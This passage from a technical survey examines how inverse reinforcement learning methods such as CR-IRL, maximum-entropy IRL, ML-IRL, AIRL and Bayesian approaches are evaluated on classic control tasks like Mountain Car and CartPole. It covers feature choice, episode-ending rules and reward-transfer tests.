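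### What leaving out velocity assumes

A Mountain Car state consists of position and velocity, but the 26 Gaussians depend only on position. This removes a lot of ambiguity. Potential-based shaping adds a term that depends on where the car goes next, which depends on its velocity and the throttle. A function of current position can't represent that term unless the potential is constant, so the function class excludes the shaped rewards that make direct comparison difficult. Using only position also means the learned reward can be plotted as a single curve, which is easy to read.

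Using these features means assuming that the expert doesn't care how fast the car is going. This is true for the standard task, but Ng and Russell knew this because they had the true reward. If a driver wanted to arrive at the flag slowly, the method would treat the slow driving as a mistake.

The assumption has some effect even in the valley version. Under the standard task's physics, a car can coast back and forth between −0.72 and −0.32, with a speed of about 0.016 at the bottom, almost a quarter of the maximum, without leaving the rewarded stretch. It earns exactly as much as a parked car. If the expert did prefer to park, the weights could reflect this only indirectly, as a peak where it parks, and not as a penalty on speed.

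Features chosen for real problems will usually miss something the expert cared about, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, calls this inevitable. The linear programme gives some warning, since a researcher can count the sampled states in which the margin is negative. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) studies a general measure of this kind, in which a reward is more compatible with the demonstrations the closer the expert's return under it is to the best possible return. A large gap between the two returns would mean that the features are too poor or the expert is careless, but a small gap is weaker evidence, because a reward that is zero everywhere has no gap.

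### Features built from the expert's own policy

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), tried to avoid choosing features by hand. Their method derives them from the demonstrations, and they tested it on Car on the Hill, among other tasks.

Car on the Hill also puts an underpowered car in a valley, but with different rules. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) uses a version in which position runs from −1 to 1, speed may not exceed 3, and the car can only accelerate fully left or fully right. Reaching the right-hand edge within the speed limit earns +1. Going over the left-hand edge or breaking the speed limit earns −1, and every other step earns 0. All three events end the episode, and discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one.

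The car in Car on the Hill can fail by leaving over the left edge instead of the right. From rest at the bottom, it has to swing once in the opposite direction before it can leave on either side, and the left edge is closer and lower. A constant reward of −1 per step would therefore send it over the left edge, so an IRL method can't succeed just by learning that each step has a negative reward. This makes Car on the Hill a better test than standard Mountain Car, which looks almost identical.

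Metelli and colleagues' method, CR-IRL, works in four stages:

1. Fit a policy to the recordings by behaviour cloning. For Car on the Hill this was a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean given by a network of radial basis functions (bumps, like Ng and Russell's Gaussians).
2. Find features of the action values that are consistent with this policy being optimal. At an optimum, a small change to any policy parameter θ leaves the expected return unchanged, so E[∇_θ log π(a|s) Q(s, a)] = 0, where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s. On a finite set of recorded state-action pairs this is a set of linear equations, and standard matrix software lists all the functions Q that solve it.
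3. Turn each value feature into a reward feature by subtracting its average over the policy's actions in that state. This is potential-based shaping, with the value function as the potential.
4. Choose the weights. A flat spot in the return could be a minimum as well as a maximum, so the method looks at second derivatives and prefers the reward under which the return falls fastest as the policy moves away from the expert's.

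The second stage leaves many features to choose from. With 1,000 distinct recorded pairs and a policy with 50 parameters, there are 50 equations in 1,000 unknowns, so there are at least 950 independent features. A policy with more parameters gives more equations and narrows the choice, but Metelli and colleagues warn that the reward then has to explain every detail of the fitted policy, including accidental ones.

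CR-IRL recovers a reward without solving the forward problem or needing a model of the physics. For Car on the Hill, the expert was an optimal policy that took a random action 10% of the time, and CR-IRL received 20 of its trajectories. Metelli and colleagues then trained new policies with fitted Q iteration, which learns action values from a stored batch of transitions. Training on the recovered reward produced good policies in fewer iterations than training on the true reward, and the resulting policy had a higher return than the behaviour-cloned one.

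A new policy trained on the reward has an advantage over behaviour cloning because it can leave out the expert's random actions, which a clone copies along with the deliberate ones.

The advantage over the true reward is less surprising than it sounds, because Metelli and colleagues measured how quickly the solver learned. The true reward of Car on the Hill is 0 until the episode ends, so it gives the solver very little guidance, while the recovered reward rates every action by the expert's standards. Feedback on every action usually speeds up learning, but it need not encode the goal of the task. Since the new policies drove the same car on the same hill, the experiment can't show whether the recovered reward encodes the goal or mainly the expert's habits.

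CR-IRL's rewards are also much harder to inspect. The features are lists of numbers attached to recorded state-action pairs, and for unrecorded pairs the method averages over the nearest recorded neighbours. The researcher can add a large penalty where the expert never went, which helps with imitation but isn't evidence that the expert disliked those states.

### Selecting from a list of polynomials

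Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept readable features and automated the choice among them. Their candidates are the state variables, their squares and the products of every pair, so a state with d variables gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates. Gymnasium represents Pendulum with three variables, CartPole with four and Acrobot with six, which gives 9, 14 and 27 candidates.

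IRL methods of this type adjust the weights until the learner's average features match the expert's. The features stop at squares and products because perfectly matching the averages of all terms up to second order gives the learner's states the same means, variances and correlations as the expert's.

To select features without seeing any rewards, Baimukashev and colleagues rely on the assumption that the expert is slightly random and that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its return. Trajectories that are more typical of the expert should then have higher returns. They estimate how densely the expert's data cover each region of the state space, multiply the densities of all the states in a trajectory, and take the logarithm as a stand-in for the return. Each candidate, summed over the trajectory, gets a score for how well it predicts this number. The score is the F-statistic,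 which for a single feature equals

F = (N − 2)r² / (1 − r²),

where N is the number of trajectories and r is the correlation. Ranking by F is therefore the same as ranking by the strength of the correlation. The best candidates go into the reward, and a loop of 100 rounds finds their weights, training a policy in each round and comparing its features with the expert's.

The rule tests each feature alone, so it can't detect when two features carry the same information. In Pendulum, sin²θ summed over an episode is always 200 minus the sum of cos²θ, and the two get identical scores. Multiplying the densities also ignores the order of the states. In Acrobot, the expert's episodes vary in length, and each additional step adds a term to both the log probability and each feature's sum. Features that mostly measure episode length may rank highly for this reason, in which case the ending rule would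 affect which features are selected.

Baimukashev and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the features. These are the average true returns over ten test episodes, along with published benchmark scores for agents trained on the true reward:

| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random selection | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
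| Hand-picked | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Automatic selection | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Benchmark, true reward | −157.0 | 500 | −73.5 |

Automatic selection is the only method that did reasonably well on all three tasks, and the paper reports all three as successes. That is generous for Acrobot, where the arm took 83% more steps than the benchmark agent. The CartPole score is also below 475, the library's threshold for solving the task. On Pendulum, the benchmark agent's score has a standard deviation of 88.7 across episodes, so ten episodes are too few to tell which of the three best feature sets is better.

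The hand-picked features worked only on Pendulum, even though the people who chose them knew the tasks and had refined their choices by trial and error. The CartPole scores of 8.4 are worse than those from random actions, which keep the pole up for about 20 steps. An agent has to push the same way almost every time to fail that fast, so the recovered rewards probably made it worthwhile to drop the pole. State variables alone can't express balance, because a weighted sum of position, angle and their velocities is always highest at one edge of the range and never in the middle.

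### When the features already contain the answer

Pendulum's true reward penalises θ², the square of the speed and, very slightly, the torque. The square of the speed is on the list of candidates. The square of the angle isn't, because Gymnasium reports the angle as a sine and a cosine, but a close substitute is available:

θ² ≈ 3.29 − 4 cos θ + cos 2θ, with cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ.

This approximation accounts for 98% of the variation in θ² over uniformly distributed angles. The features can also produce the constant 3.29, since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Apart from the tiny torque term, the method only had to find a few coefficients for a formula whose terms the features already provided.

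The same identity puts Acrobot's true reward on its list. The sum cos²θ₁ + sin²θ₁ with a weight of −1 on both terms is a reward of −1 per step. The list also contains the height of the arm's free end, which is

−cos θ₁ − cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

The state variables alone include only the first of these three terms, which may be why they failed.

CartPole's candidate features have no such identity, so they can't produce exactly +1 per step, but they can come close enough to pass the test. With positive weights on x² and θ², the reward is never negative, so an agent has a reason to keep the episode going, even though the reward per step is higher when the pole leans. A score of 454.9 isn't enough to tell this reward from one that favours an upright pole.

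Success under these conditions is weak evidence that a method can find an unknown goal. A researcher who doesn't know what a human driver wants also doesn't know which features to list, and a list long enough to be sure of covering the driver's goal will also allow many wrong rewards that fit the driver's behavior just as well.

Known features are still useful, though, because they isolate the inference step. An IRL experiment can fail because the features can't express the goal, because the method picks the wrong weights, or because the solver doesn't learn. Putting the true reward on the list rules out the first cause. In the CartPole column, for example, the full list scored only 114.7, even though it can express every reward that the automatically selected features can. It can't have lacked a suitable reward, so the fault must lie in the fitting or the training. Baimukashev and colleagues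 suspect noise and accidental correlations. They also found that on Pendulum and Acrobot the smaller set brought the learner's states closer to the expert's, although the returns were about the same.

The reply justifies using these tests to check an algorithm, as an engineer checks a new scale with a weight of exactly one kilogram. Some recent work, such as *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025), takes the features as given and improves only the search for weights. Its method chooses each step size so that the features of the learned behaviour stay close to those of the demonstrations. But the reply doesn't justify claiming that a method can discover goals. To support that claim, researchers have to keep the answer off the list of features or, like Ng and Russell, change the goal while keeping the features.

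### Reading the recovered formula

More recent work on inspectable rewards uses larger simulated robots. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) extended the selection method to four of them. They added third-order terms to the candidate features and estimated the probability of each state from the one before it, which fixes the problem with the order of states. They also stress that the observations leave out the robot's horizontal position and the torques, which directly determine the true reward.

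The true reward was easier to find than this suggests. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the true reward is mainly for moving forward, and the observations include forward velocity. That variable has the largest weight in the recovered formula, 1.59. Across 150 expert trajectories, recovered and true returns had a correlation of 0.78. A policy trained on the recovered reward scored 5,514, compared with 6,806 for the expert.

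The formula does offer a way to change the behaviour. Doubling the weight on forward velocity raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. HalfCheetah's formula has 12 parameters, while the adversarial methods in the same comparison stored their rewards in networks with 609, and nobody would know which of those to change.

Even a short formula can be misinterpreted. The authors read the term −0.06 × s₁₆ × s₈, where s₁₆ is the angular velocity of a joint and s₈ is the forward velocity, as a match for the true reward's penalty on torque. But a torque penalty has to penalize effort in both directions, while this term penalizes the joint for turning one way and rewards it for turning the other. The two directions swap when s₈ changes sign.

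*GRACE* (2025) goes further and uses a language model to write the reward as a commented computer program. In its program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a comment says that a negative first state variable earns a bonus because it is typical of the expert's states. But the next line adds twice the variable whenever it is negative, which is a penalty. With the other lines included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the program gives slightly more reward for the sign that it associates with the learner. This is visible in the code but would not have shown up in a return score. The comments also describe the variables by whether their values are typical of the expert or the learner, and hardly mention what the robot is supposed to do.

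## Neural and Bayesian methods judged by return

Most newer IRL methods store the reward in a neural network, which can't be read as a short formula. Researchers usually judge these methods by return, comparing the learner's score with the expert's. Some train a new policy on the learned reward, but many only score the policy that was trained alongside it. On the classic tasks, that policy can match the expert because the reward is good, because it copies the expert's actions, or because it benefits from the rule for ending episodes.

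### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many of these methods build on maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes a slightly random expert, who chooses between actions by their long-run values Q. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*, write such an expert's policy, called the *soft policy*, as

π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a'),

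where the sum runs over all actions a', and

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a').

If the three throttle settings in Mountain Car have values of −60, −61 and −62, the expert chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. V is the most the agent can expect to earn when it receives a bonus for acting unpredictably at each step, on top of the reward. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

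The method looks for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. The log-probability of one action is Q(s, a) − V(s), or r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s). Over a whole trajectory, the V terms cancel in pairs, just as shaping terms do, which leaves

L = (expert's expected discounted return under r) − E[V(s₀)].

V(s₀) is the value the soft learner can achieve from the starting state, so the best reward minimizes how much the learner can gain over the expert.

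To improve the reward, the method follows the gradient of L with respect to the reward's parameters θ:

∇L = E_expert[Σ γ^t ∇r(s_t, a_t)] − E_learner[Σ γ^t ∇r(s_t, a_t)].

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r is the list of features, so each weight changes in proportion to the expert's discounted feature total minus the learner's. The updates stop when the totals match. Many policies can match the expert's totals. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this kind, maximising the likelihood selects the most random of these policies, which explains the method's name.

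The rule for ending episodes affects this gradient. If the reward includes a constant b in every state, as a neural network's output usually does, the gradient for b is the discounted length of the expert's episode minus that of the learner's. In Mountain Car with γ = 0.99, an expert that needs 110 steps and a learner that fails for 200 give 66.9 − 86.6 = −19.7, so the update lowers the reward everywhere. In CartPole with the same γ, an expert that lasts 500 steps and a learner that lasts 20 give 99.3 − 18.2 = 81.1, so the update raises it everywhere. The method gets the sign of the reward from episode lengths, without comparing positions or angles. If all episodes have the same length, the gradient for b is zero.

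The entropy bonus also favours long episodes. With three actions it can reach log 3, about 1.10 per step, and it stops at termination if the software gives the final state a value of zero. Under Mountain Car's true reward of −1 per step, a car that acts at random therefore gains about 0.10 per step, and the soft learner does best by avoiding the flag. It would do better to reach the flag only if the penalty exceeded 1.10. In CartPole, the bonus can reach 0.69 per step, so the soft learner keeps the pole up even when the reward is zero everywhere. Giving the bonus a small weight reduces this bias, and adding an absorbing state where the agent keeps choosing actions and receiving the bonus removes it.

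### Mountain Car on a grid

The original algorithm needs a finite list of states. To run it on Mountain Car, researchers can divide position and velocity into a grid and give each cell its own reward. They use the simulator to estimate how each throttle setting moves the car between cells. Each round then has three steps:

1. Work backwards from the reward to find V and the soft policy in every cell.
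2. Work forwards from the starting states to find how often that policy visits each cell.
3. Raise the reward in cells that the expert visits more often than the learner, and lower it in cells that the expert visits less often.

A coarse grid distorts the physics. In a 20-by-20 grid, each cell is 0.09 wide in position and 0.007 wide in velocity, but the engine changes the velocity by only 0.001 per step. If a programmer simulates one step from the centre of each cell, the car stays in the same cell under all three throttle settings in 240 of the 400 cells. These include every cell where an episode can start, so the car never leaves its starting cell.

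It is better to simulate many points from each cell and record how often the car moves to each neighbour. A car drifting right at 0.0035 per step then has about a 4% chance of entering the next cell. This gets the average speed right but makes the motion random. The car can keep its speed on the steep part of the hill by luck, so driving straight at the flag sometimes works. This makes the expert's backward swing look less necessary than it is, and the method may assign extra reward to the left-hand slope to account for it.

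The grid also gives a car at 0.43 the same reward as one that has reached the flag, because the cell containing the flag runs from 0.42 to 0.51. Ng and Russell's 120-by-120 grid is much more accurate, since one push of the engine takes the car most of the way across a velocity cell. But it has 14,400 cells, and a 110-step demonstration visits at most 110 of them. If each cell had a separate reward, the data would provide very little information about most of those rewards.

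Maximum-entropy IRL can still do well on Mountain Car. In *Learn to Exceed* (2020), Tao and Cao report that it achieved an average return of −123, the best of the methods they compared, but it needed 30,000 training episodes, while their own method was limited to 5,000.

### ML-IRL: improving the reward and policy in turn

Much of the computation comes from the nested loop, which solves the forward problem again after each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues' maximum likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) updates the reward without fully solving the forward problem each time. In each round, it estimates Q for the current policy and reward, and makes the new policy proportional to exp Q. It then samples one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory, totals the reward's gradients along each, and uses the difference to adjust the reward.

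This works if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, apart from errors in estimating Q. If the reward is a neural network, this only guarantees that the method approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer help. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method finds the most likely weights, as long as the researcher knows the true reward of one reference action in every state. Without that knowledge, the policy still approaches the expert's but the weights may not approach the true ones, so a good return can't confirm the reward even in this ideal case.

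Standard Mountain Car doesn't quite fit the theory, because the proofs assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can always get back to every state. In a task that never ends, ruling out negative rewards does no harm, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. But Mountain Car normally ends at the flag, and there a reward that is never negative doesn't encourage the car to reach the flag quickly unless the reward continues after it arrives.

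In their supplement, Zeng and colleagues compare ML-IRL with maximum-entropy IRL on Mountain Car, using different numbers of expert trajectories, and conclude that ML-IRL converges faster. They check the recovered reward on other tasks. On a small gridworld with 30 demonstrations, ML-IRL was again faster than maximum-entropy IRL and about as accurate. In a transfer test, they learned a reward on one version of the simulated robot Ant and used it to train a policy on a version with different dynamics. That policy scored 188, compared with 320 for one trained on the true reward. The Mountain Car result matters when computing time is limited, but it isn't evidence that ML-IRL recovers a better reward.

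### Recursive Deep IRL: learning within an episode

In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) update the reward even more often. They replace the maximum-entropy objective with an upper bound, a sum of differences between the expert's cost and the learner's, where cost means negative reward. This lets them adjust the reward as each expert sample arrives, without storing earlier ones. They also use second derivatives to set the step size, which is practical because the network has only two layers of 16 units.

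For CartPole and Mountain Car, the experts were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and each IRL method was given a single trajectory of states without actions. The learner chose its actions with a sampling-based controller called MPPI instead of training a policy. At every step, MPPI simulates many random action sequences, gives more weight to those with higher learned reward, and acts on their weighted average. It simulated 2,000 sequences of 50 steps for CartPole and 3,500 sequences of 85 steps for Mountain Car. This approach requires a simulator, and its long look-ahead handles much of the exploration that makes Mountain Car hard for ordinary learners.

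Ghanem and colleagues ran each method 12 times, using the same controller throughout. The baselines include SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's, and guided cost learning, a neural version of maximum-entropy IRL. The scores are true returns, normalised by the expert's and averaged over all training episodes.

| Method | CartPole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
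| SQIL | 0.947 | −0.001 |
| GAIL | 0.934 | 0.236 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.920 | 0.247 |
| AIRL | 0.953 | 0.233 |
| ML-IRL | 0.938 | 0.253 |
| Recursive Deep IRL | 0.993 | 0.680 |

Because the average includes early episodes, it reflects learning speed as well as final performance. A method that scored 0.5 in the first ten of 100 episodes and 1 in the rest would average 0.95, about the same as the CartPole baselines. Ghanem and colleagues report that their method converged within one CartPole episode, but an episode here means 150 expert samples and 150 updates. The other methods made 15 passes over the data after each episode.

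The Mountain Car gap is much larger, although the spread across runs is also large, at 0.32 for Recursive Deep IRL. The scale is also unclear, because every return in standard Mountain Car is negative. Dividing by the expert's return would therefore always give a positive number, and a failed episode would score higher than a good one. Readers can use the scores to rank the methods, but not to work out how many steps the car took.

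Fast convergence may also come partly from tracking the expert. Each update makes the expert's latest state more attractive and the learner's own state less attractive, and the controller replans at once. The learner could therefore follow the expert through the episode even if none of the successive rewards would work alone. The returns come from episodes in which the reward was still changing, so they don't rule this out. Freezing the final reward and running the controller from a new starting state would show whether that reward works alone.

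Both tasks were the library's standard versions, whose episodes can end early. One way Ghanem and colleagues suggest to bound the cost is to use a network whose output can't go below zero, which makes the reward zero or negative everywhere. That sign is right for Mountain Car but would be wrong for CartPole, unless the controller's simulated sequences continue after the pole has fallen.

### Bayesian methods

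A Bayesian method returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. It multiplies a prior, which describes how plausible each reward is before any demonstrations, by the probability of the expert's actions under that reward. A distribution suits inverse reinforcement learning because many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Early methods were slow because they proposed thousands of rewards and solved the forward problem for each one.

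Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a method called AVRIL. One neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward in each state, and another gives Q. AVRIL trains both at once by maximising, over the recorded steps,

log[exp βQ(s, a) / Σ exp βQ(s, a')] − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a')).

Here β sets how reliably the expert picks the best action, q is the learned distribution over rewards, and KL measures how far q is from the prior. Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a') is the reward that the Q-network implies for a step. The last term links the networks by requiring that reward to be plausible under q.

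As Chan and van der Schaar point out, the first term of AVRIL's objective alone is behaviour cloning, and the other terms only adjust the result. The learner then chooses actions from Q without using the reward network, so AVRIL can reach a high return even if the reward it learns is poor.

The tests of AVRIL on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, used 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 expert trajectories. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) used the same set-up for their method, ValueWalk, and averaged the return over 300 test episodes. Neither method used the simulator in training, so the ending rule affected only the test episodes.

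ValueWalk proposes Q first and calculates the reward from it, which takes far less computation than calculating Q from the reward. On a gridworld with 144 states, it took 0.77 seconds per independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for an older method. Unlike AVRIL, ValueWalk keeps a whole distribution over Q, and the learner takes the action with the highest median value.

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with AVRIL, behaviour cloning and energy-based distribution matching, another offline imitation method, taking the scores for those three from the AVRIL paper. ValueWalk and AVRIL both came close to the expert with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. As in AVRIL's tests, the learner chose its actions using Q, so these scores don't test the recovered reward.

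Another test measured how well each method predicted the expert's actions in 100 unseen trajectories. ValueWalk's predictions improved with more data. AVRIL's improved consistently only on LunarLander, where their average log-probability started at about −10. Guessing at random among the four actions would give −1.4, so AVRIL had initially assigned very low probabilities to some of the expert's actions.

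The inferred rewards could be checked in a 3-by-3 gridworld, where the true reward was 10 in a final corner cell and −30 in a dangerous cell next to it. ValueWalk's distribution concentrated around the true values everywhere except the final cell, where it allowed both positive and mildly negative rewards. The expert might go there to collect a reward or to escape penalties elsewhere, and the demonstrations are consistent with both. AVRIL's distribution was far too narrow, and the true rewards of the final and dangerous cells were extremely unlikely under it. AVRIL also rated the dangerous cell no worse than most others, because the expert never entered it. A version of AVRIL that was given the gridworld's dynamics corrected this last error.

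*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, continues the same approach. Their new method approximates a distribution over Q with a neural network, which makes it fast enough to learn from the raw images of two Atari games. They also test it on LunarLander and a driving simulator, but on none of the four classic tasks. They again use gridworlds to check the accuracy of the reward distribution, because ValueWalk can provide a reference there.

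### Stereo IRL: a reward that rises with speed

Tao and Cao show the rewards they recovered for CartPole and Mountain Car. Their method evaluates each trajectory with several discount factors, because an observer doesn't know which one the expert used, and averages the results into what they call *stereo utility*. The reward is a neural network that takes only the state as input. They train it alongside the policy but update it less and less often. The method needs at most 20 demonstrations over 5,000 episodes.

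The discount factors affected the results on Mountain Car. The method failed with 0.9 alone. The car took 146 steps on average with 0.995 alone and 135 with both. A state 100 steps into a trajectory has a weight of about 0.00003 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.61 with 0.995, so the flag hardly affects the reward when 0.9 is used alone.

The recovered Mountain Car reward is about zero in most states and positive near the flag, where it rises with the car's speed. The bonus near the flag is a reasonable way to express the goal, since discounting makes an early arrival worth more. The effect of speed is harder to justify. Tao and Cao consider it sound because a faster car has more kinetic energy and is more likely to get up the hill. Potential-based shaping could reward speed for that reason, but it would cancel the bonus at termination, which the recovered reward does not do. If arriving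 fast raised the bonus by 10%, a car with a discount factor of 0.995 could increase its return by taking up to 19 extra steps for a longer run-up.

The car could also collect a positive reward indefinitely by staying just before the flag, because the engine is stronger than gravity beyond x = 0.39. The trained car didn't do this, but its policy was learned at the same time as the reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the final reward might do so.

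For CartPole, Tao and Cao plot the learned reward against position and angle, with both velocities fixed. The plot is roughly a plane, which they consider close to the true reward of 1 per step. The comparison holds only if the plane is horizontal, because a tilted one favours one side of the track or one direction of lean. But even a tilted plane rewards the learner for keeping the pole up if the reward is positive everywhere, because every extra step then adds to the return.

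### Ceilings, cloning and constant rewards

Tao and Cao also compared several methods by return. They raised CartPole's step limit from 200 to 1,000 and kept the rules that end an episode early.

| Method | CartPole | Mountain Car | Continuous Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 798 | −247 | 76 |
| Behaviour cloning | 886 | Failed | 72 |
| Maximum-margin IRL | 983 | −153 | 81 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Not available | −123 | Not available |
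| Stereo IRL | 1,000 | −143 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 972 | −162 | 82 |

Stereo IRL reached the CartPole step limit in every test episode, so its score can't show how much longer it could have balanced the pole. The limit also makes it hard to see differences between versions of the method. Four sets of discount factors scored between 998 and 1,000 on CartPole, although one of them failed on Mountain Car. Ghanem and colleagues used a lower limit of 150 steps, so a cart slowly drifting off the track can still get a perfect score.

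Behaviour cloning did better than the demonstrator on CartPole. The demonstrator there is a standard linear controller, which pushes right whenever

−0.93x − 2.02ẋ + 32.3θ + 11.0θ̇ ≥ 0

and left otherwise. A clone only has to learn the ratios between four numbers, and a single 200-step recording provides 200 examples. A trained neural network may follow a less tidy rule, but the task doesn't require one. Cloning is much less effective on harder tasks. With five expert trajectories on Hopper, the one-legged robot, Zeng and colleagues report a return of 103 for cloning, 3,290 for ML-IRL and 3,531 for the expert.

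Cloning failed on standard Mountain Car, so the methods that succeeded there must have learned something cloning missed. But the true reward is constant in both Mountain Car and CartPole, so the last row of the table shows what a learner can achieve on these tasks from the sign of the reward alone. That learner beats the demonstrator on both, so Tao and Cao's method could have outperformed the expert without learning a detailed reward.

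Stereo IRL did better than this baseline by 28 steps on CartPole and 19 on Mountain Car. Both differences are smaller than the baseline's standard deviation across test episodes, which was 148 steps on CartPole and 41 on Mountain Car. In a separate set of 1,000 Mountain Car trials, the two policies tied at 135 steps.

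## Changed conditions and other things the tasks leave untested

In nearly all of these experiments, the learner drove the same car on the same hill as the expert. A recovered reward can succeed there either because it captures the goal or because it captures what success looks like under that particular physics. A transfer test, which repeats the retraining test under changed conditions, can distinguish between these explanations.

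### A bonus for speed at the valley floor

In Mountain Car, a car that passes the lowest point of the valley moving right at a speed below about 0.037 rolls back before the top, even at full throttle. Every successful demonstration therefore contains a faster pass, and an IRL method could mistake that pass for part of the goal. For example, it might return a reward of −1 per step, plus a bonus of 50 for each pass to the right at 0.035 or faster.

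In the original task without discounting, this reward has the same best policy as the true reward, so a retraining test does not reveal a problem. Every car that reaches the flag collects the bonus at least once, and going back for a second bonus takes about 60 steps, which loses more than the 50 points it adds.

The number 60 comes from the physics, though. Stronger gravity makes the car swing faster, and a stronger engine turns it round sooner. Treating the motion as continuous gives these approximate figures:

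| Physics | Steps for one extra fast pass | Best policy under the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | Drive to the flag |
| Gravity 20% stronger | 56 | Drive to the flag |
| Gravity doubled | 45 | Keep rocking |
| Engine three times as strong | 37 | Keep rocking |

With the stronger engine, a car at position −0.5 could drive straight to the flag in about 34 steps, for a return of about −34 under the recovered reward. If it rocks back and forth instead, it can make five fast passes in a 200-step episode and raise that return to 5 × 50 − 200 = 50, but its return under the true reward is then −200, the lowest possible.

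A transfer test with 20% more gravity would not have revealed the fault, so the size of the change matters. One way to check whether the change is large enough is to run a copy of the expert's policy in the changed task. If the copy still does well, the change was too small to show that the reward adds anything. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this baseline, using behaviour cloning to make the copy.

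The step penalty without the bonus would pass every test in the table, because the simulator still ends the episode at the flag. Transfer tests on Mountain Car and CartPole therefore need fixed-length episodes, just as ordinary tests do.

### Keeping the physics out of the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), who introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute many such failures to potential-based shaping. After the physics change, a shaped reward stored by state and action still contains the potential of the state the action used to lead to, as in the corridor with the swapped wires.

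AIRL tries to separate the goal from the shaping while it learns. Its discriminator uses the function

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g and h are neural networks. The network h can absorb the shaping, and the researcher carries only g over to the new task. Fu and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, an ideal solution gives g equal to the true reward plus a constant. (As before, the constant is harmless only in fixed-length episodes.)

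They also prove that a recovered reward that depends only on the state will work under all dynamics, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and the original dynamics meet a technical condition. The theorem doesn't cover the valley-floor bonus, which fails even though it depends on little more than position and velocity. The theorem requires the recovered reward to reproduce the differences in long-run value between all actions, not only the best action. An unnecessary swing loses 60 points under the true reward but only 10 under the reward with the bonus. A slightly random expert would reveal this difference by how rarely it made such swings, but an expert that never made them would not.

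A reward that depends only on states can't represent the penalty on force in continuous Mountain Car or the torque term in Pendulum. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider the restriction to states too strict. Their method keeps the actions, but first converts states and actions into a representation that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible.

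Most transfer tests of this kind use Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The expert runs on four working legs, and the researcher then disables two. In *f-IRL* (2020), a policy trained on the transferred reward learned to crawl, using the disabled legs as supports. This gait doesn't appear in the demonstrations, so the reward must have captured something about moving forward. The paper also reports that its own AIRL runs couldn't match the performance Fu and colleagues published, so it quotes their figures instead.

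Other rewards fail when the Ant is injured. In the test where ML-IRL's reward led to a return of 188, the worst of the transferred rewards led to −1. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) attributes the failure of one method, IQ-Learn, to a reward that mixes the goal with the expert's actions and the dynamics.

### Same goal or new goal

A failed transfer test is evidence against a reward only if the old goal still applies. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) distinguish changes to the dynamics from changes to the goal. More friction in a robot's joints changes how it has to move, but not where it should go. In an empty grid, moving the goal from the agent's right to its left reverses the rewards without changing the rules of movement.

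By this standard, changing gravity, engine power or the starting position is a fair test of a Mountain Car reward. Moving the flag is harder to classify. In the standard task, the ending rule specifies the flag's position, so the true reward still applies after the flag moves. The valley-floor bonus, however, makes a detour of up to 50 steps worthwhile.

In a fixed-length version, the recovered reward itself has to encode the flag's location. If its only inputs are the car's position and velocity, it can't change when the flag moves, so a car trained on it should go to the old location. It would be unfair to blame the IRL method for that. To test whether a method has learned "go to the flag" rather than "go to 0.5", the researcher has to make the flag's position an input to the reward and vary it in the demonstrations.

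Gymnasium's documented options cover few of these changes. This is what the Farama Foundation lists for each task:

| Task | Documented settings | Fixed in the code |
|---|---|---|
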